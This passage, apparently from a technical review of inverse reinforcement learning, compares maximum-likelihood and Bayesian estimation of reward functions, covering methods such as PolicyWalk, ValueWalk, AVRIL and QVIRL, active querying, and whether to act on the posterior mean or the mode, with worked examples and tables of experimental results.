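Ratia and colleagues had already objected that an algorithm can do well on grids with random rewards just by finding the best location, so they designed grids where the route matters. In one, a narrow passage beside a pit leads to a slightly better corner. The teacher earned 0.996 there, maximum likelihood earned 0.987, and policy matching and MWAL, a method based on feature counts, each earned more than 0.95. On a second grid, with paths leading to a goal, all three methods came close to the teacher.

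The algorithms' results differed clearly on a sailing problem, in which the learner steers a boat to a goal while the wind changes at random. Most moves take between 1 and 4 units of time, but sailing into the wind takes 100,000. Each algorithm received 5,120 demonstrations, and the researchers averaged the results over ten runs. They also tried two shortcuts for computing the gradient. One ignores the effect of the weights on the optimal policy, and the other uses only one step of lookahead.

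| Method | Reward, full gradient | Reward, policy held fixed | Reward, one step ahead | Same action as teacher, full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −11.76 | −11.76 | −11.76 | 93.9% of states |
| Policy matching | −1,630 | −2,035 | −416 | 90.9% of states |
| MWAL | −15,440 | −395 | −16,814 | 83.9% of states |

The teacher also scored −11.76. Policy matching agreed with the teacher almost as often as maximum likelihood did, but lost over 1,600 units, mostly because of a few moves into the wind. This is plausibly because the squared error in any one state is bounded, whereas the log-likelihood falls without limit as the model's probability for a recorded action approaches zero. The shortcuts for maximum likelihood did not worsen its results here, and they cut its running time from 332 seconds to 53 and 35 seconds.

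These results support maximum likelihood over other methods that return a single reward function. Neither study included a Bayesian method, and both used simulated teachers and gave the learner the right features.

### When there is no maximum

Suppose a teacher compares A and B three times and picks A every time. If Δ is the reward gap between them, the likelihood is the Bradley-Terry probability of picking A, cubed:

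| β × gap | Likelihood of three out of three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.9999 |

As the gap Δ grows, the likelihood rises towards one but never reaches it. The log-likelihood has slope 3β(1 − P), where P is the probability of picking A, and this slope is positive for every finite gap. No finite gap maximizes the likelihood, so the maximum-likelihood estimate does not exist. The same would happen if the teacher picked A thirty times out of thirty. But if the teacher picks B in a fourth comparison, the estimate exists, at βΔ = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

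The driver's single trip round the block had the same problem. The maximum-likelihood estimate was six minutes only because six was the largest number the learner considered.

With several features, the maximum-likelihood estimate does not exist if some change in the weights makes at least one recorded choice look better against its alternatives and none look worse. A teacher who never errs produces such data as long as some of her choices were strictly better than the alternatives, because scaling up her true weights always makes her recorded choices more probable. The problem is therefore more common with reliable teachers than with careless ones. It can also arise in large models, since a parameter that affects only a few choices can easily have one-sided data.

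One remedy is to limit the size of the weights, as Ratia and colleagues do by requiring the weights' absolute values to add up to one. In the three-comparison example, the estimate is then the largest gap the limit allows, because the likelihood is highest there. Another remedy is to subtract a penalty, such as (λ/2)(βΔ)², from the log-likelihood. The best value of βΔ is then 0.9 if λ is 1, 2.4 if λ is 0.1, and 4.2 if λ is 0.01. The data show which option the teacher prefers, but the size of the estimated preference depends largely on the penalty. Stopping the search early, as Vroman does after a set number of iterations, also keeps the weights finite, but the estimate then depends on the number of iterations.

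Without a limit or penalty, the MLE is the posterior mode under a flat prior, so calling that prior neutral does not remove the difficulty.

### Uncertainty without a prior

A learner does not need a prior to say how uncertain its estimate is. The usual measure is the standard error, which comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. A sharp peak means that nearby rewards fit much worse, so the estimate is precise. For the driver, the standard error after n evenings is

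1 / (β √(n p(1 − p)))

where p is the probability that she turns left. With one left turn in four evenings, the estimate is 2 minutes with a standard error of about 1.05, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 4 minutes. If she keeps up the same proportions for 100 evenings, the interval narrows to between 1.6 and 2.4. During roadworks that lengthen the detour to four minutes, the larger sample supports turning left, while the smaller one leaves some doubt.

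A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. It does not mean that the driver's preference has a 95% probability of lying inside this particular interval, a claim that requires a prior.

A confidence set can exist even when the MLE does not. For the teacher who picked A three times out of three, a learner can keep every value of βΔ that gives this record a probability of at least 5%, which means every value above −0.54. This set has no upper bound, and it includes some values at which B is slightly better. A cautious learner can choose the policy whose worst-case value over such a set is highest, which is the idea behind pessimistic maximum likelihood.

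Ordinary standard errors assume that the formula for the reward is right, for example that it really is a weighted sum of the chosen features. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, drop this assumption but keep the soft Boltzmann model. They use the logarithm of the teacher's choice probabilities as a stand-in for the reward. With β set to one, this equals

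log P(a | s) = R(s, a) + γ E[V_soft(s′)] − V_soft(s)

The extra terms change the value of every policy by the same amount, so they cancel when the learner compares two policies. The learner can therefore estimate how much better one policy is than another without first choosing a reward function, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same.

A flexible model, such as a neural network, can estimate the choice probabilities, but its errors may bias the comparison. Van der Laan and colleagues correct for this by adding a weighted average of the model's prediction errors on recorded transitions, with larger weights for situations that the policy under study reaches more often than the teacher did. Fitting the model on some demonstrations and computing the correction on others prevents overfitting from making these errors look too small.

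In simulations with 10,000 demonstrations, the correction reduced the bias in the estimate of one policy's value from 0.082 to 0.014. Across two tasks and three sample sizes, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 90 to 97% of runs, and coverage was lowest at the smallest sample size.

They also applied the method to a 1987 survey of American workers, covering 731 illnesses. Each day, a sick worker chose whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. To get intervals for the rewards themselves, the researchers had to set one option's reward to zero, and they used working without seeing a doctor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the estimated reward for working and seeing a doctor on the first day of illness was −1.51, with a 95% interval from −1.90 to −1.12.

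The theory requires every action to have a probability above some positive minimum in every state, so it excludes teachers who never take certain actions. It also treats the discount factor as known, but the choice of discount factor can change the estimate by more than the sampling error. The estimated reward for staying at home without seeing a doctor was 0.18 (interval −0.08 to 0.43) with a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.86 (interval 0.35 to 1.37) with a discount factor of 0.99, and neither interval contains the other estimate.

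## Bayesian estimation: priors, posteriors and how they are computed

Subtracting the penalty (λ/2)(βΔ)² from the log-likelihood keeps the maximum-likelihood estimate finite. Maximizing the result gives the posterior mode under a Gaussian prior on βΔ with mean zero and variance 1/λ. Bayesian estimation uses an explicit prior and keeps the whole posterior instead of just the mode. This requires a prior that suits the task and a way to compute the posterior, which almost never has a simple formula.

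### What different priors assume

With little data, the prior matters a great deal. For the teacher who picked A over B three times out of three, the posterior mean of βΔ depends on the prior as follows:

| Prior on βΔ | Posterior mean |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 0.9 |
| Uniform from −5 to 5 | 3.0 |
| Uniform from −10 to 10 | 5.6 |
| Uniform without limits | Does not exist |

Doubling the range of the uniform prior nearly doubles the estimate. If the range has no limits, there is no posterior, because the likelihood approaches one as the gap grows, so the area under it is infinite.

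Ramachandran and Amir suggest five priors for the reward of each state:

| Prior | Shape | Suitable task |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Flat between −Rmax and Rmax | One about which the learner knows only the limits |
| Gaussian | Peak at zero, very thin tails | One in which most states hardly matter |
| Laplace | Sharper peak at zero, thicker tails | The same, but with a few large rewards |
| Beta | Peaks at both ends of the range from 0 to Rmax | Reaching a goal |
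| Ising | Links the rewards of neighbouring states | One in which similar states have similar rewards |

The Gaussian and Laplace priors differ mainly in how much probability they give to extreme rewards. A reward at least four standard deviations from zero has a probability of about 1 in 16,000 under the Gaussian and 1 in 290 under the Laplace. A learner with a Laplace prior will therefore more readily attribute a teacher's behaviour to one large reward than to many moderate ones. Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's linear-programming algorithm returns the posterior mode under a Laplace prior, if the teacher is optimal and the learner knows her whole policy.

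"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" recommends a Beta prior for planning problems, where most states have low rewards and a few goals have high ones. But the prior it gives, with density proportional to 1/√(r(Rmax − r)), is symmetric. It puts about 20% of the probability in each of the lowest and highest tenths of the range, so a state is as likely to have a high reward as a low one. A Beta distribution skewed toward low rewards would fit the paper's description better.

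These four priors treat each state separately. The Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets, has a density proportional to

exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states. H shifts all the rewards up or down, and J sets how strongly neighbours influence each other. (With the signs written this way, J has to be negative for neighbours to have similar rewards.) Ramachandran and Amir used this prior for simulated adventure games, in which a player searches a dungeon for treasure. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one fact, such as whether a door is locked, and most such facts make little difference to the reward. The Ising prior recovered the rewards more accurately than the uniform and Gaussian priors.

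### PolicyWalk

To compute the posterior mean, a learner would have to average over every possible reward function. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods instead take a random walk through the reward functions, arranged so that the walk spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The average over the walk then approximates the posterior mean. Ramachandran and Amir's version, PolicyWalk, works like this:

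1. Pick a random reward function R, with each state's reward on a grid of spacing δ.
2. Find the optimal policy for R by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.
3. Pick a neighbouring reward function at random, by moving one state's reward up or down by δ.
4. Compute the Q-values of the old policy under the new reward. This is fairly cheap, because Q-values are linear in the rewards when the policy is fixed.
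5. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the one the old policy picks, run policy iteration again, starting from the old policy. The new optimal policy is usually similar, so this takes only a few rounds.
6. Divide the posterior density of the new reward function by that of the old one. Move to the new one with a probability equal to this ratio, or with certainty if the ratio is above one. Otherwise stay.
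7. Return to step 3.

The probability of the data, p(D), cancels in step 6, so the learner never has to compute it. Suppose the walk is at 2 minutes in the driver's table from the first section and the next proposal is 6 minutes. The ratio of prior times likelihood is (0.20 × 0.996)/(0.30 × 0.75), so the walk moves with probability 0.89. If the proposal were 0 minutes, the walk would move with probability 0.56.

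### A normaliser that is not constant

There is a problem with the density that Ramachandran and Amir give for step 6. They write the posterior as

p(R | D) ∝ exp(α Σ Q(sᵢ, aᵢ)) p(R)

where α is their symbol for the rationality level. The Boltzmann formula also divides each choice's weight by the total weight of all the actions available. They fold these totals into a constant, but the totals depend on the Q-values and therefore on the reward function, so they don't cancel in the ratio.

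In the driver example, going round the block has the same Q-value however much she dislikes left turns. Without the totals, her choice therefore gets the same weight under all three candidates, and the posterior equals the prior. Her choice is informative only because she passed up the left turn, whose Q-value appears only in the total. Leaving out the totals also favours reward functions that are high everywhere, because adding a positive constant to every reward raises all the Q-values, and thus the formula's density, without changing the teacher's choice probabilities.

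Later work generally includes the totals. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) call the original formula "ad hoc" and probably the method's weakest point. In their tests on random problems and mazes, a sampler that used the full Boltzmann formula and also estimated the rationality level found policies that beat the teacher's, while their implementation of the 2007 method did not improve on the teacher on average. The two methods also differed in their priors and starting points, so the comparison doesn't show how much the missing totals mattered.

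### How long the walk takes

A random walk gives the right answer eventually, but it could take impractically long. Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior and N states, PolicyWalk gets within ε of the posterior in a number of steps proportional to N² log(1/ε), provided that Rmax shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The proof shows that the log of the density is nearly concave, meaning that it departs from a single-peaked shape by at most

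b = 2αN Rmax / (1 − γ)

The general bound on the number of steps contains a factor of exp(2b), which stays constant only if N × Rmax does. The proof uses the formula without the totals, but a similar argument works when they are included, because the corrected log-likelihood also varies by an amount proportional to Rmax.

Because of the condition on Rmax, the theorem guarantees fast sampling only for teachers who become more random as the number of states grows. Ramachandran and Amir argue that the condition is harmless because multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But in the Boltzmann model, shrinking the rewards has the same effect as lowering the rationality level α. With 1,000 states, α = 1, γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1/1,000, no two Q-values can differ by more than 0.02, so the teacher picks the better of two actions at most 50.5% of the time. Raising α to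 compensate brings the exponential factor back.

Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and rewards drawn from a Gaussian distribution. One simulated teacher had learned by trial and error and stopped just short of the optimal policy. The other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither teacher's mistakes followed the Boltzmann formula, and the learner's uniform prior did not match the Gaussian distribution of the rewards. PolicyWalk still recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and produced better policies. On a 16-state problem, its samples resembled the set of reward functions that would have produced the same demonstration.

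### From Q-values back to rewards

PolicyWalk still has to solve a planning problem whenever a proposed reward changes the optimal policy. Doing this thousands of times is manageable on a small grid but infeasible when each planning problem requires hours of neural network training.

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by reversing the calculation. Finding Q-values from rewards requires planning, but finding rewards from Q-values takes only a subtraction:

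R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

For example, if a road has a Q-value of −10 and leads to a junction where the best option is worth −6, then driving along the road has a reward of −4, ignoring discounting. Their method, ValueWalk, takes its random walk through Q-values. At each step it does the following:

1. Propose a Q-value for every action in every state.
2. Compute the rewards from the equation above.
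3. Look up the prior density of those rewards and multiply it by a determinant. This corrects for the change of variables, since equal volumes of Q-values can correspond to unequal volumes of rewards.
4. Multiply by the likelihood, which needs only the Q-values, and accept or reject the proposal.

All of this is differentiable if a smooth average replaces the maximum. ValueWalk can therefore use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior to make long moves that it is still likely to accept. PolicyWalk's short moves produce samples that closely resemble one another, so a fair comparison counts effective samples, the number of independent draws that would be equally informative. The table gives the seconds needed for each one:

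| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian moves | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, PolicyWalk would take almost three days to produce a thousand effective samples, and ValueWalk would take 13 minutes. The researchers compared the two methods' results on the nine-state grid, where the posteriors matched.

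That grid also shows why a full posterior can be more useful than a separate error bar for each state. The teacher walked to a goal with a reward of 10, where the episode ended. Some posterior samples gave the goal a mildly negative reward, because she might have gone there to escape something worse. In all of those samples, other states had negative rewards too, a connection that separate error bars would not show.

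ValueWalk remains slow on larger problems. On three standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, it took 2 to 19 hours.

Another way to avoid planning is to use data from related tasks whose rewards are already known, such as hospital treatment records that state the doctor's goals. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, estimate the likelihood of a choice under a candidate reward from how often people with similar known rewards made similar choices. They prove that with enough data of both kinds, the posterior concentrates on the reward functions that predict the same behaviour as the true one. The proof requires known rewards that cover the range of possibilities and a prior that gives some probability to rewards near the true one. The method works poorly when there are many separate rewards to estimate. It already made errors on a grid with 25 rewards, so for larger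 problems they describe the reward by a few features.

### Fitting an approximate posterior

Variational inference replaces the random walk with an optimisation problem. The learner picks a convenient family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and searches for the member q that is closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log q(R) − log p(R | D) when R is drawn from q. Substituting Bayes' rule gives

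KL(q, posterior) = log p(D) − { E[log p(D | R)] − KL(q, prior) }

Since log p(D) does not depend on q, minimising the divergence means maximising the expression in braces. Its first term favours distributions that explain the demonstrations, and its second penalises moving away from the prior.

The first term still contains the likelihood, which requires Q-values for every reward function that q might produce. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) avoids this by training two neural networks together. One gives a mean and variance for each reward, and the other learns a single set of Q-values. To keep the networks consistent, an extra term with weight λ favours solutions in which the rewards implied by the Q-values are probable under q. The method, called AVRIL, takes minutes to train.

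Chan and van der Schaar applied AVRIL to intensive-care records, in which doctors decided each day whether to put a patient on a ventilator and whether to give antibiotics. AVRIL predicted held-out decisions more accurately than the other methods they tried, and its estimated reward for ventilation rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell, which makes medical sense. But nobody knows the doctors' true reward function, so this test can't show whether AVRIL's uncertainty was well calibrated.

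In problems with known rewards, AVRIL's standard deviation was far too small. Many sets of Q-values could explain the same demonstrations, but AVRIL ties its rewards to just one. On a three-by-three grid, its standard deviation was below 0.2 in five states where the true posterior's was between 40 and 64. The results also depended heavily on λ, with nearly all the uncertainty vanishing at λ = 0.5 and the posterior essentially matching the prior at λ = 0.1.

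QVIRL (Bajgar et al., 2026) combines ValueWalk's reversal with variational inference. A neural network gives each Q-value a mean, a standard deviation and a set of coordinates, and Q-values with nearby coordinates are strongly correlated. These correlations matter because choices reveal only differences between Q-values, so a learner can be sure that one action is better than another while knowing little about the value of either.

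Two steps need approximations. The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so QVIRL replaces it with a Gaussian of about the same mean and variance. It also has to average the Boltzmann formula over uncertain Q-values. For two actions, it does this by shrinking the average gap Δ between them:

P(better option) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ / √(1 + 3β²v/π²)))

where v is the variance of the gap. If β = 1 and Δ = 2, a learner that is sure of the gap expects the better action 88% of the time. If the gap has a standard deviation of 2, it expects that action only 79% of the time. The training objective differs slightly from the expression in braces, because it uses the logarithm of the average probability instead of the average logarithm. With all these approximations, only testing can show whether the result is close to the true posterior.

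### Is the uncertainty about right?

A posterior is calibrated if, over many problems, its 90% credible intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. Bajgar and colleagues checked this on 100 random eight-by-eight grids. On each grid, a simulated Boltzmann teacher with β = 2 gave five demonstrations of five steps each, so the learner saw at most 25 of the 64 states. ValueWalk provided 5,000 samples as a reference. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100.

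| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside 90% intervals | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Teacher's action probabilities inside 90% intervals | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Return when optimising the mean reward | 75 | 71 | −22 |
| Return when optimising the worst tenth of cases | 76 | 67 | 37 |

AVRIL's policy for the mean reward was worse than acting at random, even though the researchers had tuned λ on separate grids to bring AVRIL as close as possible to ValueWalk.

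QVIRL's intervals were as well calibrated as ValueWalk's, but calibration is a weak test here because the learners knew the teacher's β and their prior was the distribution from which the researchers had drawn the rewards. A learner that ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior would also have had about 90% coverage. The returns are better evidence that QVIRL learned from the demonstrations. QVIRL was less accurate about extreme cases. When it optimised for the worst tenth of the reward functions in the posterior, its true return fell by four points, and its worst-tenth score, measured with ValueWalk's posterior, rose only from 49.0 to 49.7.

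The researchers also tested QVIRL with deliberately wrong values of β. With few demonstrations, it predicted the teacher's best action more accurately when it assumed a less reliable teacher than the real one. Overall, slightly underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it.

On two larger tasks, landing a spacecraft and driving on a highway, QVIRL reached the teacher's level with fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with, and its results varied less between runs. These tasks had no reference posterior, so nobody knows how well calibrated QVIRL was. The width of the prior was also chosen to suit the size of the true rewards, a size that someone learning from a real person would have to guess. QVIRL also needs its own λ here to balance the prior against the data.

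The largest test used two Atari games, with only the screen's pixels as input and 20 demonstrations per game. The main baseline was IQ-Learn, a leading imitation method that learns a single set of soft Q-values. The last two columns give the log-likelihood of actions in held-out demonstrations, where higher is better.

| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score | Pong log-likelihood | Space Invaders log-likelihood |
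|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | 597 | −14.8 | −18.7 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 | −12.4 | −9.0 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 | −8.8 | −18.6 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 | −2.1 | −5.2 |

QVIRL and IQ-Learn played about equally well, with differences within the margin of error. QVIRL predicted the teacher's actions much better, mainly because the other methods sometimes gave almost all the probability to an action the teacher did not take. But its predictions were still poor. If the log-likelihoods are averages per action, as their size suggests, a learner that gave equal probability to the six actions normally available in these games would score −1.8, better than QVIRL in both games. These results show that a Bayesian method can play from pixels as well as a leading point-estimate method, but they give little reason to trust its probabilities at this scale.

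Training QVIRL took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders on one graphics processor. The smaller tasks took 2 to 15 minutes on a single processor core.

### Choosing the next demonstration

A learner can use its uncertainty about the reward to request the demonstration that would help most. One common criterion is expected information gain, the entropy of the current posterior minus its expected entropy after the teacher responds.

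In the driver's table, the learner is unsure whether she would give up 0, 2 or 6 minutes to avoid a left turn, and its posterior has an entropy of 1.54 bits. Suppose the learner can watch her once more and can choose how long the detour will be:

| Detour | Expected information gain |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.32 bits |
| 4 minutes | 0.57 bits |
| 10 minutes | 0.01 bits |

A four-minute detour is the most informative because she would probably take it only if she were willing to give up six minutes. With a ten-minute detour, she would almost certainly turn left in all three cases.

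Arora and Doshi describe early methods in which the learner asked about states where it was most uncertain what the teacher would do. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies expected information gain to whole demonstrations, so the learner chooses a starting state and the teacher demonstrates from there.

Information about the reward is not always useful, however. If detours in the driver's town never exceed one minute, it makes no difference whether she would give up two minutes or six. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) therefore bases the choice of question on value loss. Its method, ActiveVaR, draws reward functions from the posterior and computes how much the learner's current policy would lose under each one, from every possible starting state. It then takes a pessimistic estimate for each state,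 such as the 95th percentile of the losses, and asks the teacher what to do in the state where this estimate is highest. The learner stops asking when the highest estimate falls below a chosen threshold. This rule depends on a well-calibrated posterior, because an overconfident one would make the learner stop too early.

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL with active querying. On random grids, with up to 30 queries chosen by expected information gain, QVIRL improved almost as fast as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. On the spacecraft task, expected information gain and ActiveVaR both did much better than choosing starting states at random.

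The teachers in these tests were simulated, and the researchers modified the spacecraft simulator so that it could start from any state the learner chose. A human driver couldn't start a demonstration from some states, such as the middle of a near miss. Brown and colleagues also let the robot act from a state where it might perform badly, while the teacher marked which parts of its behaviour were good or bad. In grid worlds, an earlier method that chose such trajectories by information gain needed fewer queries than ActiveVaR to reach the same loss, but it took over 14 minutes to choose each query, compared with a hundredth of a second for ActiveVaR.

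## Which reward to act on: mean, mode or maximum likelihood

A learner with a posterior over rewards still has to choose a policy. The usual way is to pick one reward function, such as the posterior mean, the posterior mode or the maximum-likelihood estimate, and optimise it. In the driver's table, the mean was about 3 minutes, the mode 2 and the MLE 6. If the detour takes 2.5 minutes, a learner using the mean or the MLE goes round the block, and a learner using the mode turns left. Each choice could cost her the following, in minutes:

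| Minutes she would give up | Posterior | Loss from turning left | Loss from going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Expected loss | | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Turning left is probably what she wants, since it is right under two candidate rewards with a combined probability of 64%. But going round has the lower expected loss, because turning left leads to a large loss when it is wrong.

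### Why the mean minimises expected loss

Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward always has the lowest expected value loss. The proof is short:

1. Fix a policy. Its value is the sum, over all states, of each state's reward times the expected discounted number of visits to that state. The visits depend on the policy and the environment but not on the rewards, so the value is linear in the rewards.
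2. The policy's average value over the posterior is therefore its value under the average reward.
3. So the policy that is optimal for the mean reward also has the highest average value.
4. Value loss is the best possible value under the true reward minus the policy's value. The best possible value does not depend on the learner's policy, so maximising average value minimises average loss.

The theorem is stated for any p-norm of the losses from different starting states, but the argument only works for sums and weighted averages. It fails, for example, for the largest loss, which is the case p = ∞. Suppose a policy's actions in two starting states are wrong with probabilities 0.4 and 0.35, never both at once, and each mistake gives a loss of 1. The expected largest loss is 0.75. Replacing the second action with one that is wrong with probability 0.4, but only when the first is also wrong,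 lowers the expected largest loss to 0.4, even though the new action is worse on average.

The guarantee requires the right prior and the right model of the teacher, because the average is over the learner's own posterior. The mean also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every number in one candidate reward function doubles its contribution to the mean but leaves its optimal policy unchanged. The theorem assumes that the learner commits to a policy now, so it leaves out the benefit of asking another question first.

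Ramachandran and Amir proved the result for the teacher's own environment and left open how well it would transfer to another. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proves that planning with the average reward also minimises average loss in a new environment, or under a limit on costs. The first step of the original proof still works if the learner counts visits in the new environment. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same linearity argument for any given transition probabilities.

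### A chain where the mean fails

In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim argued for the mode rather than the mean. They objected that the mean averages over infinitely many reward functions that conflict with the teacher's behaviour, so the policy optimal for it can conflict with that behaviour too.

Their example has five states in a row, s₁ to s₅, and a discount factor of 0.9. Action a₁ moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. Action a₂ always leads to s₁. The true rewards are 0.1 in s₁, 1 in s₅ and 0 in between, and the teacher always takes a₁. The learner knows the three zero rewards and has to estimate the other two, R₁ and R₅, which lie between 0 and 1.

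An agent that keeps choosing a₂ in s₁ stays there forever and earns R₁/(1 − 0.9), or 10R₁. Solving the Bellman equations for a₁, and assuming that a move off either end leaves the agent in place, gives these conditions:

- In s₁, a₁ is better only if R₁ is below about 0.26 × R₅.
- In s₂, a₁ is better only if R₁ is below about 0.32 × R₅.

The true ratio is 0.1. Choi and Kim used Gaussian priors centred on the true rewards, with a standard deviation of 1. The posterior mean fell outside the region where a₁ is always best, and the policy optimal for that mean chose a₂ in s₁. With a flat prior, it chose a₂ in s₂ as well. The mode gave the correct policy under both priors. Staying put in s₁ instead of following the correct policy lowers the value from 2.14 to 1.00.

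The prior's peak is at the true reward, but its mean is not, because restricting the two Gaussians to the range from 0 to 1 moves their means to 0.47 and 0.54. This favours the mode in Choi and Kim's example, which they present as a failure of the mean despite a prior mean equal to the true reward. The flat prior favours the teacher's behaviour even less, giving a probability of only 13% to rewards under which a₁ is best everywhere. The demonstrations raised that probability, but not enough to move the mean into the region where a₁ is best everywhere. The mode under the flat prior is the MLE, at R₁ = 0 and R₅ = 1, which exaggerates the difference between the two rewards but still gives the right policy.

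The example does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem is about average loss when the true reward is drawn from the posterior, and Choi and Kim tested one true reward that was atypical under the prior. Similarly, if our driver would in fact give up two minutes, the mode's left turn is better than the mean's 2.5-minute detour, although the mean has the lower expected loss.

The example shows that a flat prior over rewards can strongly favour some behaviours. A learner that considers every value from 0 to 10 minutes equally likely in effect assumes, before seeing any data, a 90% chance that the driver prefers a one-minute detour to a left turn. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this kind of bias occurs for all three common models of the teacher: optimal, Boltzmann over optimal Q-values and Boltzmann over soft Q-values.

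Lazzati and Metelli propose priors that give every policy equal weight in the teacher's environment. Under these priors, the mean reward for an optimal teacher is 1 for the action she took in each state she visited and 0 for the other actions there. For a teacher who uses soft Q-values, it is the logarithm of the probability that she chooses each action. A learner that optimises these rewards mostly repeats the teacher's actions. In one simulation, they reversed the controls, so that "left" moved the agent right, and the learner still tended to press the same buttons. This is the wrong generalisation if the teacher cared about where she ended up. A prior that favours no policy leaves out the knowledge that people usually care more about where they end up than about which buttons they press.

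### Older methods as posterior modes

Choi and Kim also show that several earlier algorithms compute a posterior mode if the likelihood can take the form exp(β × f), where f scores how well a reward function fits the demonstrations. One of them is maximum margin planning, a 2006 method that looks for a reward under which the teacher's policy beats the alternatives by a clear margin.

| Method | Score f | Prior |
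|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled paths | Value of the demonstrations minus the best possible value | Flat |
| Maximum margin planning | The same difference, or its square as a penalty | Gaussian |
| MWAL | Smallest advantage over the teacher in any feature count | Flat |
| Policy matching | Minus the squared error in choice probabilities | Flat |
| Maximum entropy | Log-probability of the observed paths | Flat |

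This makes it easy to add prior knowledge to an older method by replacing its flat prior. But of these scores, only the maximum-entropy score is a log-probability of the teacher's choices under a stated model of how she chooses. The result therefore doesn't mean that the older methods were doing Bayesian inference about a plausible teacher.

### What happened in experiments

Choi and Kim compared the estimators on grids divided into square regions, each with its own reward weight. They drew the weights from a Gaussian with variance 0.1, and 30% of moves went in a random direction. The learner saw ten optimal demonstrations of 50 steps each. The table shows the average value loss over ten sets of demonstrations, with the distance between the true and estimated weights in brackets, and lower is better for both.

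| Grid and number of weights | Mean, flat prior | Mode, flat prior | Mean, true prior | Mode, true prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24, 36 weights | 1.38 (3.27) | 0.13 (4.45) | 2.21 (0.86) | 0.16 (0.83) |
| 24 × 24, 144 weights | 0.80 (5.67) | 0.57 (8.46) | 0.54 (1.36) | 0.45 (1.30) |
| 32 × 32, 64 weights | 0.35 (3.78) | 1.63 (5.68) | 0.50 (0.98) | 0.41 (0.94) |
| 32 × 32, 256 weights | 2.24 (7.89) | 1.34 (10.50) | 0.90 (1.71) | 0.77 (1.62) |

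Choi and Kim conclude that the mode was consistently better than the mean. With the true prior, the mode was better in all eight comparisons, though often only slightly. But with the flat prior, the mean had the smaller weight error on all four problems, and on the 32 × 32 grid with 64 weights it also had a much smaller value loss, 0.35 against 1.63.

On the smallest problem, the mode under the flat prior, in effect a bounded MLE, had the lowest value loss in the table, 0.13, but a weight error of 4.45, compared with about 1.9 for setting every weight to zero. With the true prior, the mode's weight error fell to 0.83 while its value loss stayed about the same, at 0.16. Maximum margin planning had nearly the same weight error, 0.85, but a value loss of 10.74. These results suggest that the numerical accuracy of a reward function doesn't reliably predict how well a learner will act on it.

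The prior affected behaviour more when there were more weights to learn. On the largest problem, with 1,024 weights, it cut the mode's value loss from 2.17 to 0.87. Choi and Kim report no posterior means for that problem or for the one with 576 weights.

The results with the true prior are surprising, because the weights came from that prior and the mean should have had the lowest expected loss. One possible reason is that the teacher was optimal but the likelihood allowed for mistakes, so the posterior gave too much weight to rewards that conflicted with her behaviour. Another is that the learner estimated the mean with a random walk, which took far longer to converge than the search for the mode. A mean loss of 2.21 on the easiest problem, four times the loss with 144 weights, looks more like poor sampling or chance than a property of the exact mean. With only ten sets of demonstrations,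 chance could also explain some of the smaller differences.

In a second test, a simulated car raced to a goal. The teacher valued the goal at 1 and each step at high speed at 0.1. Both estimates put the ratio of speed to goal too high, at 0.33 for the mean and 0.29 for the mode. Too high a reward for speed makes the car keep driving fast instead of finishing, so the small difference between the estimates had a large effect. The teacher needed 20 steps, the mode's policy 25 and the mean's policy 33. For a teacher who preferred to drive slowly, both estimates led to the right policy. The prior's peak, with the goal at 1 and everything else at 0, was again close to the true reward.

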